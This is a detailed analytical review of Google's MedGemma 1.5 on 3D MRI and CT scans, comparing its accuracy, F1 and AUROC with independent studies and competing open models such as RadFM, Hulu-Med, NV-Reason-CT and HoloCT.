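| 40% | 90% | 200 | 950 | 17.4% |

In the example with 65% for both, 97% of the no answers are right, a much higher share than for the yes answers. But 95% of the patients don't have the condition, so the 97% is only about 2 points better than a program would get by answering no for everyone.

A yes answer is more likely to be right when the condition is common. Doctors usually order a knee MRI because they already suspect an injury, so tears should be far more common among these patients than in the general population. If 30% of them had a tear, and sensitivity and specificity were both still 65%, 44% of the yes answers would be right. That is better than the 30% chance of a tear before the test, but a radiologist would still have to read every scan.

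### The case for fine-tuning

Google doesn't claim that the model is ready for this kind of use. Golden and Mahvar call its abilities with three-dimensional scans early and imperfect, and present the scores as a baseline. They write that developers "will achieve improved results" by fine-tuning the model on their own data. The technical report says more cautiously that the model is unsuitable for deployment without clinical fine-tuning, which "may improve results".

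This is a fair answer to the clinical example if fine-tuning on MRI helps. A direct test would be to fine-tune MedGemma 1.5 on MRI scans and compare its accuracy on the same test cases before and after. No such study seems to have appeared by early December 2026, almost eleven months after the release.

*Beyond Fluency* (2026) comes closest. It describes fine-tuning MedGemma 4B to write reports on MRI scans of the lower spine. The team used QLoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters in a compressed four-bit format and trains a small set of additional ones, in this case 20.4 million, or 0.47% of the model's total. At four bits each, the frozen parameters take up only about 2 gigabytes, so a small research group could use the method.

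The project also went beyond what Google had trained the model for. Google's MRI collection has no spine examinations and only axial slices, whereas the project's spine images were sagittal, which run lengthwise through the body from front to back. But writing a spine report is a different task from answering Google's yes-or-no questions, so the project doesn't show how far the 64.7% might rise.

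Mammography provides clearer evidence. *MammoWise* (2026) tested MedGemma on assigning BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The best prompt gave an accuracy of 25%, and adding retrieved reference material raised this to 32%. After QLoRA fine-tuning, the model reached 64% when it wrote the whole report at once and 75% when it filled in one field at a time. This very large gain from a poor start supports Google's general argument. However, mammograms are flat images, so the model didn't have to combine evidence from dozens of slices and several MRI sequences.

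Results from a model built only for knees suggest that MRI remains difficult even with specialised training. In *Knee3DVLM*, Baizhigitova, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined a 2-billion-parameter language model with two encoders that process whole volumes, one for each of two MRI sequences. They trained it on about 5,900 examinations for which experts had graded the damage in each part of the joint. On 1,074 test examinations and 57 yes-or-no findings, its balanced accuracy was 71.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so chance is again 50%.

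That figure isn't directly comparable with Google's 64.7%, because many of the 57 findings, such as cartilage damage in one region of the thigh bone, are much more specific than "is there a meniscal tear?". But even with expert grades to learn from and only one joint to assess, the model scored just 21 points above chance. A little fine-tuning may not be enough to take MedGemma from 65% to 90%.

Baizhigitova and colleagues also compared the two sequences. The sequence that highlights fluid was better for meniscal tears and bone marrow damage, while the thin-slice sequence was better for cartilage. Using both gave the highest overall scores. A team that fine-tunes MedGemma on knees may therefore gain as much from choosing the right sequences as from adding patients.

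### Independent tests on brain MRI

Several groups outside Google tested MedGemma on brain MRI in 2026, but most used versions other than 1.5. None appears to have tested MedGemma 1.5 on a whole MRI volume in a single prompt, which is what the 64.7% measures.

Bradley Erickson and Sara Salehi of the Mayo Clinic came closest in November 2026 with *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*. They tested MedGemma 1.5 4B and four other models "zero-shot", meaning without fine-tuning, on seven tasks, two of which used brain MRI. MedGemma and two of the other models had to answer with a single letter, and Erickson and Salehi recorded the probability of each possible letter. The remaining two, Clef and d1, are built for quick decisions and give a probability for every option directly. For the MRI tasks, each model received one slice at a time, and Erickson and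 Salehi averaged its probabilities over all the slices of a volume.

In one task, the models had to judge how badly a patient's movement had spoiled a scan. Experts had graded the motion in 436 scans as little or none (129), moderate (109) or severe (198). The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing would score 0.5. With three grades, AUROC is the average of the values for each grade against the other two. MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.821, and the other four models scored between 0.589 and 0.709.

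MedGemma's answers were much less useful than its ranking. It called 92.7% of the scans severe, including most of the clean ones, and never answered "moderate". Its accuracy was 51.1%, compared with 45.4% for answering "severe" every time. The probability of "severe" tended to be higher for scans with more motion, but it was nearly always the highest of the three answers' probabilities. A hospital could correct for this by accepting "severe" only above a certain probability. Erickson and Salehi estimate that setting such thresholds takes a few hundred labelled cases per task.

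The other task was to identify the type of MRI sequence. The test had 400 volumes, 100 each of T1-weighted, T1-weighted with contrast agent, T2-weighted and FLAIR (a T2-like sequence in which the fluid around the brain looks dark). MedGemma 1.5 chose "T1-weighted with contrast agent" for 99.8% of them, so it was right about a quarter of the time. With an AUROC of 0.495, its underlying probabilities contained no usable information about the right answer, and no threshold would have helped.

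Google did not intend MedGemma to process volumes as single slices, and Google's own test let the model write out its reasoning before answering, so the format used here may have lowered its accuracy. But one slice is normally enough to identify a sequence, and the general-purpose model Qwen3.8-27B reached an AUROC of 0.989 with the same slices and answer format. The 3-billion-parameter model d1, which is smaller than MedGemma, reached 0.797.

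The same weakness shows up in *NeuroQA*, a collection of about 57,000 questions on 3D brain scans from 12 datasets. On its questions about the type of scan, MedGemma 4B got 16.6% right and MedGemma 27B got 9.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.2%. Guessing would give roughly 45%, so the MedGemma models were consistently giving wrong answers rather than guessing. This could matter for diagnosis, because the same bright spot can mean different things on different MRI sequences.

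Abbasi and colleagues probably tested the MedGemma 1 version of the 4B model, because they cite the 2025 MedGemma 1 report for their models and the 27B model they also tested exists only in that version. The 27B model scored 39.2% over all yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would score 39.5%. Leaving out questions that compare two scans, the 4B model did slightly worse with images (35.6%) than without them (38.6%). Google's MRI test of MedGemma 1.5 should include the same comparison of scores with and without images.

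The comparison with and without images is more informative about MedGemma than the low overall scores are. No model in the study beat 49.4%, the score from always choosing the most common answer to each type of question. Two doctors in specialist training, one in radiology and one in neurosurgery, averaged 48.9% on a sample. Many of the correct answers come from software that measures brain volumes or from clinical examinations, and a person can't reliably work them out by looking at the scan.

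Lan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *BrainTRACE*, focused on patients with at least three MRI examinations, because doctors often need to know whether something has changed. MedGemma 4B answered 24.9% of the main set of questions correctly, compared with 41.9% for the best model, GPT-5. On questions that need evidence from several slices or a whole volume, it scored 18.9%, and the best score was 42.2%. Lan and colleagues counted refusals and badly formatted answers as wrong, which can lower a score for reasons that have little to do with reading scans. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's large commercial model, scored 29.8% on the main set but only 1.2% on the volume questions, a drop that is hard to attribute to poor scan reading alone. Formatting may have lowered MedGemma's scores too.

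MedGemma's most favourable independent result is in detecting tumours. In *Confident but Unreliable*, Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026) showed six models single slices from 250 people and asked whether a tumour was visible. MedGemma 4B, apparently version 1, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, compared with 46% for Gemma 3 4B, the general model it is built on. So medical training helped it find disease even before Google added whole MRI examinations. But the training seems to have weakened some general ability. When asked whether a picture showed a brain scan, MedGemma had a balanced accuracy of only 66%, while the general models all scored above 90%.

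Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. When MedGemma was wrong, its average stated confidence was 95. Across all the multiple-choice tasks, 42.8% of its answers were wrong and had a stated confidence of at least 80. A developer therefore can't use MedGemma's stated confidence to decide which answers a radiologist should check.

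## The CT tests

MedGemma 1.5 improved much less on CT than on MRI. In a test built the same way, it answered 61.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.2% for MedGemma 1. Google also ran both models on CT-RATE, the public collection of chest CTs, where both scored lower than a program that answers yes to every question.

### The internal test

*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* lists 1,229 examples for this test, all from the outpatient network that supplied the training scans. The questions cover seven conditions:

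- Head: haemorrhage
- Chest: cardiac calcification and suspicious lung nodules
- Abdomen and pelvis: aortic aneurysm, kidney stones, tumours and appendicitis

As in the MRI test, the labels come from radiologists' reports, and each condition has equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 61.1 |
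| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.0 |
| MedGemma 1 4B | 58.2 |
| MedGemma 1 27B | 57.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 |
| Qwen3 VL 4B | 52.8 |

If each example is one question, the 2.9 points between the two 4B versions of MedGemma come to about 36 more correct answers. That could be luck. Both models answered the same questions, so the margin of error depends on how often only one of them was right:

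margin = 1.96 × √(*d* / *n*)

Here *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly, and *n* is the number of questions. The margin reaches 2.9 points when *d* is 27%. *d* could easily be that high for two models that each get about 40% of the questions wrong, but Google doesn't report *d*.

The same reasoning applies to the two Gemini models. One scored 1.8 points higher than MedGemma 1.5 and the other 0.1 lower, so the three are best regarded as level. That is a respectable result for a model that runs on a single graphics card, although Google again adjusted the prompts to suit MedGemma. On MRI, MedGemma 1.5 beat both Gemini models.

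### Why CT may have gained less than MRI

Google trained MedGemma 1.5 on about 1.7 times as many CT examples as MRI examples. The technical report doesn't explain why the model improved less on CT than on MRI, and the explanations below are conjecture.

The simplest explanation is that MedGemma 1 had less to learn on CT, where it was already 8.2 points above chance, compared with 1.3 on MRI. Some of this head start may have come from the text in the prompts. The CT prompt mentions the patient's history and the "indication", or reason for the scan, and an indication such as "suspected kidney stone" is a strong hint. Plain Gemma 3 4B, which has no special medical training, also did better on CT (54.5%) than on MRI (51.1%).

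A head start can explain a small gain, but not why MedGemma 1.5 scored lower on CT than on MRI. The CT questions may be harder. Kidney stones and lung nodules are often only a few millimetres across, and a CT scan usually has more slices than an MRI examination, so the 85-slice limit discards more of it. But meniscal tears are also small, and MRI examinations lose slices too.

Label errors could also lower the score, because Google again counted a condition as absent if the report didn't mention it. If one in ten of the cases labeled negative actually had the condition, a model that read every scan perfectly would score only 95%. Label errors also shrink the measured difference between better and worse models.

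Google has published only the average accuracy across the seven conditions. Accuracy for each condition would help to separate these explanations. For example, if the model did well on aneurysms and haemorrhages but no better than chance on stones and nodules, the size of the finding would probably be the problem.

### CT-RATE: a test on another hospital's scans

*Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* (Hamamci, Er and colleagues, 2026) describes CT-RATE as 25,692 chest CT scans of 21,304 patients, all made at one centre without contrast agent. Each scan has a radiologist's report and labels for 18 conditions. The team labelled 1,000 reports by hand and used them to train a text classifier, which labelled the rest.

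Google tested the model on the validation part of CT-RATE, which has 1,564 scans of 1,304 patients. (A table in the technical report gives 1,558 scans.) These data are out-of-distribution, because Google hadn't used CT-RATE at any stage of development. The scans come from a hospital in Istanbul, while Google's own CT collection is American.

Unlike those in the internal test, the prompts contained no patient history, so the model had only the scan as evidence, and they asked for a yes or no without asking for reasoning first. With one question for each condition, the test took about 28,000 queries per model.

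MedGemma 1.5 scored a macro-F1 of 26.9 out of 100, compared with 23.5 for MedGemma 1 and 8.5 for Gemini 3 Flash. According to the technical report, MedGemma's lead over Gemini shows that it generalises better, and probably comes from its medical training.

In September 2026, Myronenko and colleagues, whose team is led from the chip company Nvidia, published their own test of MedGemma 1.5 on CT-RATE. They obtained a macro-F1 of 0.303, or 30.3 on Google's scale. They were presenting a competing model, NV-Reason-CT, so it is reassuring that their figure for MedGemma is a little higher than Google's. They used Google's three CT windows, its limit of 85 slices and its published prompt, but the two tests still differed:

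- **Unit of counting.** Myronenko and colleagues counted each volume reconstructed from a scan as a separate case, which gave them 3,002 cases from the same 1,564 scans.
- **Exclusions.** They used a corrected list that leaves out 37 volumes that don't show the chest, most of them head scans.
- **Slice spacing.** They resampled every scan to slices 1.5 mm apart. Google's technical report contradicts itself here: the main text describes resampled volumes of 240 slices, while the appendix describes processing without resampling.

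Any of these could account for the 3.4-point difference, and nobody has tested them separately. Myronenko and colleagues also give Google's result for MedGemma 1.5 as a range from 0.235 to 0.269, but 0.235 is the result for MedGemma 1.

### The score for always answering yes

Google used accuracy for its internal test and F1 for CT-RATE because most of the 18 conditions are uncommon. If 20% of patients have a condition, a program that always answers no is right 80% of the time and finds nobody. F1 avoids this by ignoring correct no answers:

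F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct yes answers, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. A program that always answers no has a TP of zero, so its F1 is zero.

A program that always answers yes does much better. Suppose a share *p* of the patients have the condition. The program finds all of them, so its recall is 1. Of its yes answers, a share *p* are right, so its precision is *p*. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

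F1 = 2 × *p* × 1 / (*p* + 1) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

At a prevalence of 20%, that is 0.4 / 1.2, or 0.33. A program that answers yes at random to a share *q* of the questions has an expected F1 of about 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*), which rises with *q*. A model that gets no information from the scans therefore does best by always answering yes. That strategy is a fair baseline for a model meant to read scans, but Google's results table doesn't include it.

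The baseline for CT-RATE is the average score for always answering yes, which depends on how common each condition is. *EXACT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports lung nodules in 704 of the 1,564 validation scans (45%) and pericardial effusion, or fluid around the heart, in 110 (7%). It also covers four conditions whose prevalence falls between these two, and always answering yes scores an average of 0.35 across the six. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* gives a mean prevalence of 20% for all 18 conditions in 1,000 CT-RATE reports, so the other twelve must average about 19%. If the prevalence of each of those twelve is also between 7% and 45%, the baseline for the whole test is between 0.30 and 0.33.

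MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.269 in Google's test, which is below that range, and 0.303 in the test by Myronenko and colleagues, which is at the bottom of it. By this measure, a program with no access to the scans would have matched or beaten the model in both tests.

The increase from 23.5 to 26.9 also doesn't necessarily mean that MedGemma 1.5 reads CT better than its predecessor, because answering yes more often would be enough to produce the whole gain. At a prevalence of 20%, a program that answers at random scores 23.5 if it answers yes to 28% of the questions and 26.9 if it answers yes to 41%.

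It probably also explains Gemini's 8.5. For a condition with 20% prevalence, an F1 of 0.085 means a model finds only 4 to 5% of the cases, unless its yes answers are less reliable than random ones. Gemini 3 Flash must have answered no to nearly everything. Yet it had the highest score in the internal CT test, where half the cases were positive and the prompts included the patient's history. In the MedScribe experiment with written CT-RATE reports, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored more than twice as high as MedGemma 1.5. The 8.5 is therefore weak evidence for Google's view that MedGemma generalises better.

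### Where MedGemma does see something

A model can have useful information and still get a macro-F1 below the baseline because it gives too few positive answers for some conditions. If MedGemma 1.5 had a sensitivity and a specificity of 61.1%, in line with its result in the internal test, its F1 at 20% prevalence would be 0.39, which is above the baseline.

The scores for individual conditions in Myronenko and colleagues suggest that this happened. The next table compares six of them with the score a model would get by always answering yes, calculated from the number of positive scans. Very small differences mean little, because the baseline is based on scans and the MedGemma scores are based on reconstructed volumes.

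| Condition | Positive scans (of 1,564) | F1, always yes | F1, MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule | 704 | 0.621 | 0.166 |
| Arterial wall calcification | 435 | 0.435 | 0.539 |
| Coronary artery calcification | 388 | 0.398 | 0.434 |
| Emphysema | 305 | 0.326 | 0.335 |
| Medical material (such as tubes and implants) | 158 | 0.184 | 0.261 |
| Pericardial effusion | 110 | 0.131 | 0.009 |

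MedGemma beat the baseline on both kinds of calcification and on medical material, all of which are usually bright on CT. It did no better than the baseline on emphysema, which shows as a small difference in darkness within the lung. It did far worse on lung nodules and pericardial effusion.

An F1 of 0.166 for nodules means the model found only about one in ten of the scans that had them, again assuming that its yes answers were no worse than random. If it had answered yes to every question about nodules, its macro-F1 over all 18 conditions would have risen from 0.303 to about 0.329, which shows how much the measure depends on how often a model answers yes. Using the unmodified model to look for nodules is also risky, since a false no can delay a cancer diagnosis.

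For hiatal hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, MedGemma 1.5 seems to have gone to the other extreme and answered yes for every scan. It has exactly the same F1, 0.2439, as ClinFusion-8B, an unrelated model, probably because both always answered yes. That would give this score if about 14% of the scans showed a hernia.

MedGemma's clearest successes were pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with an F1 of 0.488, and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with 0.442. In Erickson and Salehi's sample of 100 CT-RATE scans, 9 had pleural effusion and 10 had cardiomegaly. At those rates, answering yes for every scan would score 0.17 and 0.18. MedGemma would still be well ahead if both conditions were twice as common. Both conditions usually extend over many slices, so choosing 85 slices leaves out little of either.

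### Other results, and what fine-tuning might add

Erickson and Salehi tested MedGemma 1.5 on the same 18 conditions. It reached an AUROC of 0.934 on the text of 1,000 CT-RATE reports and 0.707 on 100 scans, which it received one slice at a time. The scan score is clearly better than the 0.5 expected from chance, which supports the view that the model gets some information from CT. The gap between the scores suggests that MedGemma can interpret the 18 terms but has trouble recognising the findings in images, though receiving the slices separately may have lowered its scan score.

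As on MRI, the model's yes-or-no answers were worse than its ranking. It answered 51.7% of the questions about the scans correctly. The average prevalence in this sample was 17%, so always answering no would have been correct about 83% of the time. A separate threshold for each condition could improve the answers here too.

There is less evidence for the abdomen. Myronenko and colleagues reproduce scores that the developers of Jolia, another CT model, compiled for reports on 5,125 abdominal CTs from Stanford Hospital. One measure, RadGraph-F1, calculates how far two reports overlap in their clinical terms and the relations between those terms. MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.032, and Merlin, a model trained on scans and reports from the same hospital, scored 0.237. The Stanford reports have a short section for each organ, in a fixed order. Myronenko and colleagues fine-tuned their own model to write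 in that format before testing it, because such measures are also affected by length, wording and headings. MedGemma may have lost points for style, but that seems unlikely to explain a score so close to zero.

All of these CT results are for MedGemma 1.5 as downloaded. The best indication of what fine-tuning might achieve comes from a related system in the Nvidia team's comparison, Resolution Meets Reduction. It combines plain Gemma 3 4B with a different slice encoder. Its developers kept the encoder frozen and trained the rest on 22,590 CT-RATE studies. Its written reports had a macro-F1 of 0.495, compared with less than 0.10 for MedGemma 1.5 in the MedScribe experiment. The system had the advantage of training on reports from the same hospital as the test scans. Still, the result suggests that a language model of this size can describe a chest CT much better than MedGemma 1.5 does, given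 a suitable encoder and enough local examples.

Developers who only need yes-or-no answers for a fixed list of conditions could also leave out the language model. RadFM, another medical model that answers in text, had a macro-F1 of 0.215 on CT-RATE when Myronenko and colleagues asked it about each condition in words. A different team trained a classifier on RadFM's frozen encoder and reached 0.433 on almost the same cases. The encoder's output evidently contained much more information about the scans than the written answers did. The same could be true of MedGemma's encoder, MedSigLIP, but a developer would also have to train the classifier to combine the encoder's results for separate slices.

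## Other open models for 3D scans, and Google's claim to be first

MedGemma 1.5 was not the first open language model to accept 3D scans. RadFM, a Chinese research model from 2023, did so more than two years earlier, and Hulu-Med, from October 2025, appears to fit even the more careful wording of Google's claim. Several models that process a scan as one 3D object also score much higher than MedGemma on public chest CT tests, though most of them were trained on scans from the same hospital as the test scans.

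### Google's wording and the press version

Golden and Mahvar wrote that, as far as they knew, MedGemma 1.5 was "the first public release of an open multimodal large language model" that could interpret high-dimensional medical data while still handling "general 2D data and text". The announcement uses "high-dimensional" for CT, MRI and whole pathology slides. An earlier model would refute the claim only if it was public and could handle high-dimensional medical data, general 2D data and text.

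The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* opens with a shorter version of the claim, that MedGemma 1.5 is the first publicly available language model that can interpret 3D CT and MRI images. This version leaves out the condition about 2D images and text, so any earlier open language model for such scans would disprove it. The article gives Google's fuller wording a few paragraphs later.

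### The earlier models

| Model | Paper | Input besides text | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadFM | August 2023 | 2D images and 3D scans, including CT and MRI | Public |
| M3D-LaMed | April 2024 | 3D CT | Public |
| Med-Gemini | May 2024 | 2D images, 3D CT and genetic data, in separate models | Not public |
| CT-CHAT | By March 2025 | 3D chest CT | Encoder public |
| Hulu-Med | October 2025 | 2D images, 3D scans and video | Public |
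| Merlin | 2026 (in *Nature*) | 3D abdominal CT | Public |

RadFM has 14 billion parameters and accepts several scans in one prompt, mixed with text. In *Towards Generalist Foundation Model for Radiology by Leveraging Web-scale 2D&3D Medical Data* (2023), Wu, Zhang and colleagues called it the first foundation model to unify 2D and 3D radiology images. They promised to publish the weights and had probably done so by April 2024, when *M3D* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2024) included RadFM in its tests. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, a review from June 2025, also describes RadFM as processing full 3D volumes.

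RadFM was not good at interpreting scans, and Wu and colleagues considered such models still far from clinically useful. The 3D scans they had downloaded from the internet did not include the distances between voxels, so RadFM could not learn how large a tumour was.

Bai and colleagues' M3D-LaMed reads only 3D CT. *Vision Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes CT-CHAT, from the team behind CT-RATE, as a model for 3D chest CT. Stanford's Merlin reads abdominal CT. None of the three is a counterexample to Google's full wording, because each specialises in CT.

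Google's earlier Med-Gemini model also wrote reports on 3D CT scans. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) reported that experts found 53% of these reports clinically acceptable in a test on 92 head and neck scans. The paper described Med-Gemini as the first large multimodal model to generate reports for 3D CT, although RadFM had written reports on 3D scans nine months earlier. Google doesn't publish the weights of Gemini models, so Med-Gemini doesn't affect a claim about open models.

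Hulu-Med is the strongest counterexample. In *Hulu-Med*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained on 16.7 million public or synthetic samples, including 1.3 million general image-text samples and 1.5 million general text samples. They say the models are available for download, so the models were released before MedGemma 1.5 unless they were uploaded three months after the paper. Jiang and colleagues also claim to be first to handle text, 2D images, 3D volumes and video in a single architecture.

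The Decoder's version is wrong because RadFM accepted both CT and MRI scans. Whether Google's version is right depends on what "general 2D data" means. If it means 2D medical images such as X-rays, RadFM qualifies. If it means everyday pictures, RadFM probably doesn't, since its training images were medical, but Hulu-Med does.

MedGemma 1.5 could still be the first open language model to take all three of CT, MRI and whole pathology slides. RadFM is limited to radiology, and Jiang and colleagues don't list whole slides among Hulu-Med's types of input. But Google's claim is broader, because it doesn't require a model to take all three.

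### Encoding the volume as one object

MedGemma's encoder processes each slice alone, but a 3D encoder divides the scan into small blocks and computes each block's vector using the blocks above, below and beside it. It can therefore represent a blood vessel as one continuous tube before the language model receives anything.

This takes a lot of computation at full resolution, because attention compares every patch with every other patch. For 85 separate slices of 4,096 patches each, MedGemma's encoder makes 85 × 4,096² comparisons per layer, or about 1.4 billion. If it treated the slices as one object, it would make (85 × 4,096)², or about 121 billion.

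3D models avoid this problem by shrinking the scan. Nvidia's NV-Reason-CT resamples it to voxels 2 mm wide in every direction. In a chest CT with points 0.7 mm apart and slices 1 mm thick, each new voxel replaces about 16 old ones, and a 5 mm nodule is only two or three voxels across. M3D-LaMed reduces a scan to 32 layers, or one for every 9 mm of a 30 cm chest. MedGemma loses whole slices but keeps the original detail in the rest, at least until its encoder compresses them.

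Models also differ enormously in how many tokens they pass to the language model:

| Model | Image tokens per scan |
|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 | Up to 21,760 |
| NV-Reason-CT | 13,824 |
| Merlin | 490 |
| CT-CHAT | 256 |
| RadFM | 32 |
| Jolia | 1 |

RadFM represents an entire chest with 32 tokens, which may be one reason a classifier attached to its encoder did much better than its written answers. NV-Reason-CT keeps every token its encoder produces, each covering a cube 16 mm wide. It uses about a third fewer tokens than MedGemma and leaves no gaps between slices.

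The other difficulty is a shortage of public 3D scans with matching text, described in *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025), which presents the 3D encoder COLIPRI. COLIPRI was trained on 22,676 chest CTs with reports, whereas MedGemma's encoder was trained on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs. Bai and colleagues found no existing 3D encoder reliable enough and trained theirs from scratch on about 120,000 pairs.

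Scans without reports can fill part of the gap. COLIPRI also used about 72,000 of them from a lung cancer screening trial, and *DALE-CT* (2026) lists another 3D encoder, CT-FM, trained on 148,394 unannotated scans.

A slice encoder benefits from what it learned from ordinary pictures, but 3D models can use 2D training too. Merlin's developers started with a network for 2D images and extended its filters into the third dimension. RadFM repeats a 2D image until it is four layers thick, so one encoder can process both X-rays and CT scans.

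Hulu-Med is closer to MedGemma. Both started from SigLIP, a general encoder. Hulu-Med learns from 2D images before volumes and video. Jiang and colleagues kept training the encoder throughout, which Google did not do for MedGemma 1.5. They also discard redundant image tokens, which cuts the token count for volumes and video by up to 55%.

### Scores on CT-RATE

Myronenko and colleagues collected results for many models on the 18 conditions in CT-RATE. They ran most of the models in the next table themselves, but the figures for VoxelFM and CT-SSG come from those models' developers, who used a slightly different set of scans.

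| Model | Encoder input | Trained on CT-RATE | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Reason-CT | 3D | Yes | 0.614 |
| VoxelFM | 3D | Yes | 0.581 |
| CT-SSG | Groups of three slices | Yes | 0.572 |
| COLIPRI | 3D | Yes | 0.472 |
| ClinFusion-8B | 3D and slices | Yes | 0.442 |
| CT-CLIP | 3D | Yes | 0.398 |
| Jolia | 3D | Yes | 0.359 |
| Merlin | 3D | No | 0.358 |
| M3D-LaMed | 3D | No | 0.305 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Slices | No | 0.303 |
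| RadFM | 3D | No | 0.215 |

Training on CT-RATE seems to matter more than the type of encoder. Every score above 0.36 in the comparison involved some training on CT-RATE scans, which come from the same hospital as the test cases, and CT-SSG nearly matches the best 3D models even though it works from slices. Among the models without such training, M3D-LaMed, an open model first described in 2024, scored about the same as MedGemma 1.5. Myronenko and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter version of M3D-LaMed, which is the same size as MedGemma 1.5. Neither model clearly beats the always-yes baseline of 0.30 to 0.33.

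These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the encoder, because the models also differ in training data, size and image preparation. A fair test would be to train a slice encoder and a 3D encoder on the same scans and attach the same language model to both.

### NV-Reason-CT on other collections

NV-Reason-CT combines COLIPRI's encoder with Qwen3.5-4B, a general language model about the size of MedGemma. Nvidia's team trained all the parts together on about 550,000 examples made from some 70,000 CT inputs. They then used reinforcement learning, with this score for each report:

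reward = 2 × (F1 of the listed findings) + 0.5 × (score for correct structure) + (penalty for unsuitable length)

The penalty is zero or negative. NV-Reason-CT leads VoxelFM by 0.033 in F1, but their AUROC scores are 0.871 and 0.870, so they rank patients about equally well. NV-Reason-CT turns its ranking into better yes-or-no answers, perhaps because rewarding F1 directly taught it when to answer yes.

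It scored lower on RAD-ChestCT, a collection of 3,630 chest scans it hadn't trained on, than on CT-RATE. Its AUROC was 0.796 and its macro-F1 was 0.531, for a slightly different list of conditions. The older CT-CLIP had an AUROC of 0.650 on RAD-ChestCT.

The team also tested NV-Reason-CT on scans of patients from the US National Institutes of Health, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each finding. Its macro-F1 was 0.630 for the chest and 0.576 for the abdomen. Always answering yes on a balanced test gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.667, so the model fell below that baseline, as MedGemma did on CT-RATE. Its AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.762 show that it gets some information from these scans, and different thresholds would probably improve its answers.

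The results for individual findings vary widely. The AUROC was 0.966 for fluid around the lungs, but only 0.714 for lung nodules and 0.711 for urinary stones. The 2 mm voxels may partly explain the lower scores for nodules and stones, which are small.

In a small trial, two radiologists took 26 minutes per case without the model and 13 minutes with it. But they read each of the ten cases unaided first, so they already knew the scan when they got the model's report, which must account for some of the time saved.

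### HoloCT, which also outlines what it finds

A written report doesn't show where in hundreds of slices a finding lies. To address this, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) presented HoloCT in *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation*. Segmentation means marking every voxel that belongs to an organ or lesion. HoloCT can answer a question or write a report and mark the relevant region in the same response.

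It encodes each scan twice. One encoder receives the whole scan at reduced size and produces 256 tokens. The other works at 1.5 mm resolution and produces one token for each 48 mm cube. Both sets of tokens go to the language model, which comes in 4B and 8B versions.

When the answer calls for an outline, the language model produces a special token whose vector *q* represents the target. A separate decoder computes a vector *F*(*u*) for every voxel *u*, and the model compares the two:

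probability that *u* belongs to the target = sigmoid(*q* · *F*(*u*))

The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and HoloCT marks the voxels with values above 0.5. The decoder also uses finer details from the second encoder, so the outline can be much sharper than the 48 mm tokens alone would allow.

Asking for outlines also improved the answers. On two sets of questions about abdominal organs and tumours, the 4B version's accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.0% when it had to outline the evidence. The 8B version's accuracy rose only from 75.9% to 77.1%.

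HoloCT-8B correctly answered 93.4% of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions from CT-RATE. The best competitor, the 32B version of Hulu-Med, scored 84.7% in a comparison that included MedGemma 1.5. These accuracies aren't comparable with the macro-F1 scores above.

HoloCT was trained on CT-RATE, and its lead was smaller on some unfamiliar data. Xie and colleagues scored written reports from 0 to 1 by averaging similarity of wording and clinical agreement. On RadGenome, a chest CT collection used in training, HoloCT-8B scored 0.595 and Hulu-Med scored 0.487. On BIMCV, which was kept out of training, they scored 0.268 and 0.256. HoloCT-8B led by more on reports from a Chinese hospital that was also new to it, scoring 0.384 to Hulu-Med's 0.285 for chest scans.

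Xie and colleagues also compared HoloCT-8B with four radiologists, after fine-tuning it on data from other patients at the same hospitals. It found colon lesions with 88.6% accuracy, while the radiologists ranged from 75.3% to 83.1%. For thyroid tumours, it reached 81.6%, compared with 72.3% to 78.0% for the radiologists.

The thyroid result is less impressive than it looks. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that 109 of the 141 patients had a tumour, so always answering yes would be correct for 77.3% of them. HoloCT beat the best senior radiologist by five cases, or 3.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.7 points. For colon lesions, always answering yes would be correct only 57% of the time. HoloCT led by nine cases out of 166 there, or 5.4 points, which is about equal to the margin of error.

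HoloCT and NV-Reason-CT accept only CT scans, so a developer who needs one open model for both CT and MRI would have to choose something like MedGemma or Hulu-Med.

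## Pathology slides, chest X-rays and text: gains and losses

Outside CT and MRI, MedGemma 1.5 improved most on tasks for which Google had added training data from the same source as the test. Its scores for describing pathology slides, locating structures on chest X-rays and answering questions about patient records all rose by more than 20 points. It did worse than MedGemma 1 on some older tests, including one on medical images and one on general knowledge.

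### From a whole slide to 126 patches

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin, stained slices of tissue on glass slides under a microscope. A scanner can turn a slide into a whole-slide image, a digital image with billions of pixels. MedGemma's encoder takes fewer than a million pixels at a time, so Google's code cuts the image into patches.

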